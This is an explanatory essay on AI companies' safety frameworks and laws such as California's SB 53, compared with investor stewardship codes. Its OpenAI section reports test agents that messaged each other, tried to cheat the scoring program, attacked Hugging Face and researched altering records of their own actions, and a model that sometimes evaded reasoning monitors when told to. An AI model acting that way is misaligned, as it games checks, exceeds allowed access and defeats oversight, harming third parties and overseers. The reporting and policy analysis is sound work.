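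METR reviewed the report's section on automated research. Anthropic had not yet concluded that its models had crossed the threshold for a compulsory outside review, but it gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

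According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the dispute was close. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version had understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

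METR could examine Anthropic's internal evidence but could not publish much of what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. Readers therefore know that an independent reviewer disagreed with Anthropic, but they can't fully judge who was right.

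On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first complaint about its old policy was that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

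The ambiguity of the thresholds is a good reason to write better ones but a poor reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it could apply the stricter safeguards, and it says it did. The ambiguity mainly made it harder to persuade other companies and governments. The new policy hasn't removed it either, since METR saw Anthropic's internal data and still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold for automated research.

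Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Williams and Freund accept this but reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Anthropic has since done more, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded outside evaluators, and limits on how fast AI improves itself.

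The strongest reason was the difficulty and risk of acting alone. According to a report by the research institute RAND that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real. But Anthropic made the promise in 2023 knowing that it might not manage the later safeguards alone. In the introduction to the new policy, it also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

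Anthropic's defenders can answer that it is better to change a promise before a crisis than to break it during one. Williams and Freund compare three courses. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it had to pause. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they prefer. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the same temptation remains under the new policy, which still lets Anthropic justify a dangerous model partly by comparing it with competitors' models. The board and the trust must then approve the Risk Report, which is a useful check, though neither is as independent of the company as a regulator would be.

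The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. The November filing offers some support for this argument. Anthropic declared, based on forecasts, that the most serious threshold had been met when this no longer required it to stop. But it made the declaration to investors, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading them, so securities law may partly explain the declaration.

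### Williams and Freund change their minds

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 because they worried that it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic would draw less if it acknowledged an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and defended the release there. They were less worried than some critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

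They became more favorable because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and had promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable. Also, no other developer published structured reasons for going ahead with a model, including models it used only internally. They still thought Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and suggested promises it could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

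The METR review has since partly answered the complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work. It is harder to assess the critics' other fear, that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any transparency. The Future of Life Institute's experts found in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments, but OpenAI had adopted its competitor clause before Anthropic's rewrite.

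### An explanation or a broken promise

Version 3.0 explains Anthropic's change better than most British companies have explained departures from their governance code. The investors and companies that the FRC brought together in 2011 wanted an explanation to include the background, a specific rationale, what the company would do instead and whether the departure was temporary. Anthropic gave the first three in detail. On whether the departure was temporary, it described conditions under which it would delay again but gave no date or event that would restore the general promise.

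However, comply or explain is meant for standards that somebody else wrote. A British company that combines the roles of chairman and chief executive has to explain itself every year, because the code still recommends separating them. Anthropic changed its own standard, explained the change once, and can now continue without a pause and report full compliance. Its recommendations for the whole industry partly make up for this. Anthropic does not promise to follow them, but its Risk Reports must discuss whether it meets them, so a reader can use them as a code.

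People outside the company had relied on the old wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already answered this kind of objection in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression.

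The episode is discouraging because Karnofsky is right about the text. Anthropic's board could change the policy without anyone else's consent, so the promise to pause lasted only as long as the company wanted to keep it. A careful explanation lets outsiders judge the decision, but they still did not get the pause they had been promised.

### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the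 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the leading developers are (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting.

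Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop rather than slow down. Amodei rejects a general halt because he believes authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but he recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic will.

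The six-week delay was a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than anything it is known to have done under the old promise, so a company without a commitment to pause may still hold back a model. But Anthropic chose the delay on its own judgment rather than under a published rule, and version 3.4 would not oblige it to do so again when a competitor is about to overtake it.

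## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under pressure

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI still had a similar rule. If one of its models reached the highest danger threshold in its safety framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing it until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached that threshold, and it paused part of its work. But a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's servers, which gave it a reason to stop and fix things even without the framework.

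### High and Critical

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Ability | High: the model could | Critical: the model could |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
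| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit software flaws that matter in practice | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automate AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

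Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger considerably worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-protected systems might break into OpenAI's own systems while staff are still testing it.

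The framework sets out in some detail the security that a High model needs, but has no equivalent for Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Staff test each model and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI brings in outside testers only when it thinks a model warrants them, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

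### The revision of April 2025

Before the revision, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Now it could release a High model with adequate safeguards. It also added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it:

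1. rigorously confirms that this has happened;
2. judges that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
3. publicly acknowledges the change;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

These conditions are stricter than those in many such clauses, but they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with hacking, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped 50 and still be more protective than its rival. It would have to argue that attackers could use the rival's model anyway, so the overall risk had hardly changed. OpenAI would judge that argument itself, although the public acknowledgment would let others dispute it.

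Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said after the revision that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. Their worry is reasonable, but OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its published case for releasing Astra, the first model for which doing so would have been very tempting.

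OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers it tests for before release. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of use and by monitoring for misuse. It explained that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which cover only dangers that could plausibly cause harm on the scale it defines as severe. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that detects AI-generated fakes, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Both views can be right, since a danger that is hard to test for in advance may still be serious. With persuasion outside the framework, no threshold can block a model's release because of it.

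Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Under a footnote in the new framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This saves work on minor variants, but without testing, OpenAI may miss such an increase. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

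Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that companies might downgrade a risk just as their models came close to posing it. She also criticized OpenAI and other companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" models as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. Goldman and Kahn give the example of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

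### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of models that act on their own, which were supposed to work in isolation. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat the scoring program, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, the non-profit evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

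Astra was not involved. The agents included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, but OpenAI said that an internal prototype it never meant to release had mainly driven the attack. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it used for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, so the agents were evidently working without them. A framework that focuses on what a company releases can miss this kind of danger, and the existing High safeguards had not prevented the attack.

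### What OpenAI paused

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

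OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, revealed that the company had stopped more than some of the work on Astra. It had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, gives more of the timing. Together they describe several different pauses:

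| What OpenAI paused | How long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July incident, resuming case by case | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The incident, according to the September statement |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra might be Critical |
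| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Higher standards for safety and security in training |

Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It also did not say when Astra would otherwise have come out, so outsiders cannot work out the length of the delay. It gave a figure only for monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

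Four days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its own most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even a short pause is more meaningful because OpenAI slowed down without any assurance that its main competitor would do the same, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

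### The safeguards and the case for release

OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from one another and from the internet, and encrypted saved versions of Astra. It also ran alignment tests on Astra-based models before letting staff use them.

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorized access, theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is more demanding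 than a promise that the company "may" shut a model down.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. Its main grounds were:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
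- In a simulation based on the July incident, with safeguards off, Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- OpenAI would monitor Astra after release and stop actions that looked unauthorized.
- Only a small group of testers would at first get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

This is a serious case, and OpenAI published far more of it than most investors publish about their stewardship. The figures still leave room for doubt. An attacker who fails 91 times can try again, although other filters and the monitoring might stop the next attempt. A model may also behave well in a simulation because it recognizes the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its detailed safety report, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

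OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in monitoring, one of its main safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and most of the evidence that Astra was harder to monitor came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. Still, monitoring was becoming less reliable while the company was relying on it more.

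### How much the framework mattered

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. That accurately describes the restrictions on Astra, but not the two-week pause in training, which also covered other models and, by OpenAI's September account, followed the Hugging Face incident. A company whose agents have just escaped from its test systems has to repair those systems, regardless of any commitments it has made.

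The threshold affected monitoring. OpenAI required the new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. On 7 August, after concluding that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The finding also led OpenAI to announce the problem while still uncertain, and to explain publicly why it later considered the model safe enough to release. Without the framework, it might have repaired its systems and released Astra with less explanation.

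The incident probably made the framework more effective as well. Before July, OpenAI's leaders could have treated an escape by their own models as theoretical and settled for weaker controls. By August they knew which controls had failed. The company was also losing safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. Outsiders can't separate these pressures precisely, but the incident explains the halt in training better than the framework does. The extra restrictions on Astra are better explained by the framework.

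OpenAI named stricter controls for Astra and paused only the work that did not yet meet them, although a strict reading of "halt further development" might require stopping all work. It can argue that "cannot rule out" was not yet a finding that Astra was Critical, or that naming the controls was enough to satisfy the rule. Both arguments fit the text. But if naming the controls is enough, the halt need last only until OpenAI writes a standard, and OpenAI alone decides whether that standard is strict enough.

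In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced on 18 August that it would revise it, but neither its confirmation that Astra was Critical nor its release-day safety overview mentions a new version. OpenAI apparently reached its highest threshold under rules it had expected to replace first. It was therefore deciding what a Critical model needed when it already had one and wanted to release it, which setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

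### Three dismissals

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

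OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that after the three published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI repeated that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

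The three gave different accounts of what had happened:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.
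- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The dismissed researchers also denied leaking concerns about Astra's monitoring to the news site *The Information*. In their letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and said they feared it might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting METR's access. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also thought communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at the company.

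The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping details of a personnel investigation private, and an employee can break a rule about confidential information while sincerely trying to help an evaluator. But the company has asked outsiders to accept its conclusion without showing them the evidence. Wang's account doesn't involve METR, so even if Korbak is right about his own case, METR may not be the reason for all three dismissals.

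### What METR was able to check

METR's report on the July incident is good evidence that outside checking can work. Wijk and Cotra of METR, with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. The three published findings embarrassing to OpenAI, including that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions.

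OpenAI also controlled much of the arrangement. It set the dates the investigators could examine, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the broad terms of the engagement. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

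METR had accepted similar limits before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

In a footnote to the incident report, Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their frank admission shows that an evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill even if the company pays it nothing. The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord will have the same problem, and they will also have fees to lose.

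METR's investigation was also limited to what the agents had done in July. It did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its framework in August or whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders tested some of Astra's defenses, but OpenAI's leadership made the release decision.

METR had already published its report in late August, so the dismissals do not show that OpenAI interfered with its findings, but they could affect the next investigation. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled its data and to find what was missing. If employees think an unusually helpful answer could get them fired, they will probably give shorter answers, even if the evaluator's formal access stays the same. OpenAI could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing, before an investigation begins, what its staff may tell the evaluator. Such an agreement would also have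 made it much easier to judge whether Korbak had broken the rules.

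## Laws that require companies to publish a framework and follow it

OpenAI's own leaders decided what the Preparedness Framework required for Astra and whether the company had done it. But since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. Britain and the EU had earlier set milder rules for investors, who had to publish statements about their stewardship but faced no penalty for doing little of it.

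### Compulsory statements for investors

Since December 2010, British asset managers have had to state their commitment to the Stewardship Code or describe their alternative strategy. According to a summary by the consultancy Kroll (2018), the rule applies to firms that manage investments for professional clients other than individuals, and exempts venture capital firms.

A firm can comply with the rule by posting a paragraph on its website. The British firm Corbett Keeling writes that it "fully supports the general objectives" of the code but believes the principles do not currently apply to its investments. It promises to review this every year but does not describe an alternative strategy. Another firm, Corinthia, opens its statement with almost the same sentence, which mostly paraphrases the rule. Two statements can't show how common such wording is. An explanation like Corbett Keeling's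 may also be true, because a firm that owns no listed shares has little use for guidance on voting them.

The rule did little to keep firms on the FRC's list of signatories. The asset managers that left the list in 2017 rather than improve their statements could still comply with the rule by describing an alternative strategy.

The EU went further with its 2017 Second Shareholder Rights Directive, which took effect in June 2019. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds must publish an engagement policy that covers how they monitor companies, talk to them, vote and manage conflicts of interest. They must also report every year on how they carried it out. Any that fail to do either must publish a clear and reasoned explanation. The directive made "comply or explain" on engagement, which had been voluntary in Britain, a legal requirement.

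Britain was still an EU member at the time and wrote the directive into its own rules. The FCA's *COBS 2.2B SRD requirements* oblige asset managers to tell pension funds and insurers every year how their investment strategy contributes to medium- to long-term performance and what the main risks are. This at least gets the information to the clients meant to use it. The FCA also requires firms to publish how they voted, except for votes that are insignificant because of their subject or the size of the holding. An index fund with small stakes in thousands of companies could therefore leave out many votes.

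There is little evidence that either rule changed what investors did. The statistical studies of the first UK code tested the code or the FRC's grades, not the disclosure rule. The directive is even harder to assess in Britain because the 2020 code followed it within seven months, so the hiring that asset managers reported in 2021 could be due to the directive or the code.

Savva, in *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, is skeptical of the whole British system, including these laws. He points out that the system relies on a "market for stewardship", in which clients are supposed to notice and penalize weak stewardship, and that better reporting does not guarantee they will. In his research on reports under the 2020 code, he found it hard to tell when investors had applied their policies.

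Neither rule makes poor stewardship an offense. An investor can publish an engagement policy, report that it seldom used the policy, and still comply with the law.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must publish a framework if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

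Such a company must:

1. publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators;
2. follow that framework;
3. publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks;
4. report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it confidential summaries of risk assessments for models used internally;
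5. review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition covers much smaller disasters than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a customer or former employee who spots a breach can complain but can't sue for the fine.

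Legislators had considered a stronger version. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of internally used models. This last change matters more after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI attributed mainly to a prototype it never meant to release.

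A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A fine that small won't deter a company from releasing a valuable model, though a finding that the company broke its own safety rules might worry its customers and staff.

SB 53 also lets the company decide most of what its framework contains. The law lists subjects that a framework must cover but doesn't set thresholds or a standard for the safeguards. It doesn't require an independent audit, which the six signatories of the 2026 White House accord have promised. Tyler Johnston, who founded the non-profit watchdog the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

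### Europe's code and New York's law

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The act describes these duties broadly, so the European Commission had experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them.

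Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, while one that declines must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The Commission has advised companies that don't sign to compare their own measures with the code's and warned that they may get more requests for information.

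This is close to comply or explain, except that a regulator reads the explanation and can reject it. British asset managers who rejected the Stewardship Code had to describe an alternative strategy, but nobody had the job of deciding whether it was as good as the code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

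When Mistral signed the European code, it had still not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The code requires signatories with the most powerful models to write a framework and give it to the Commission, but they have to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company can therefore satisfy the Commission with a framework that the public never sees. That may be reasonable if the Commission examines the framework properly, since it can demand answers and documents that the public can't.

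The code sets more substantive requirements than SB 53. A signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges that the model's risks meet them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

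New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it hasn't yet been tested.

### The missing risk tiers

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for a model with that rating. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

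OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

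On 28 May, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document has four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the main complaint, which is that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any category.

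OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It pointed out that it publishes safety findings for its models and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. On this account, the legal framework explains how OpenAI's existing practices fit the regulations.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives each side some support. OpenAI has a reasonable defense for the missing tiers. It wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not explicitly promise to publish the tier for each model. The framework has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are still "exploratory".

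The Midas Project's case is stronger on the missing assessment of loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so a report based on it won't necessarily include that assessment. SB 53 also counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if the potential harm is large enough.

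OpenAI had disclosed that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. The framework's middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI was supposed to say, under the framework, whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably".

If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

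### California turns to older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act against OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

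The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

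California may have practical reasons for its choice of laws. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations and order a company to change what it does, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. California also doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a particular sentence in its published framework, which would be difficult if the sentence says "as appropriate". A breach of SB 53 might still matter, because breaking another law can count as unfair competition.

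The lawsuit suggests that voluntary promises always had some legal force. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests dangerous models in secure conditions, a state can call that deceptive even if the promise wasn't in a legally required document. However, California sued only after an attack on another company. A missed assessment that harms nobody will probably attract much less attention, although finding such failures early is one of the main reasons to require assessments.

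### One framework for the law and another by choice

Anthropic also separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

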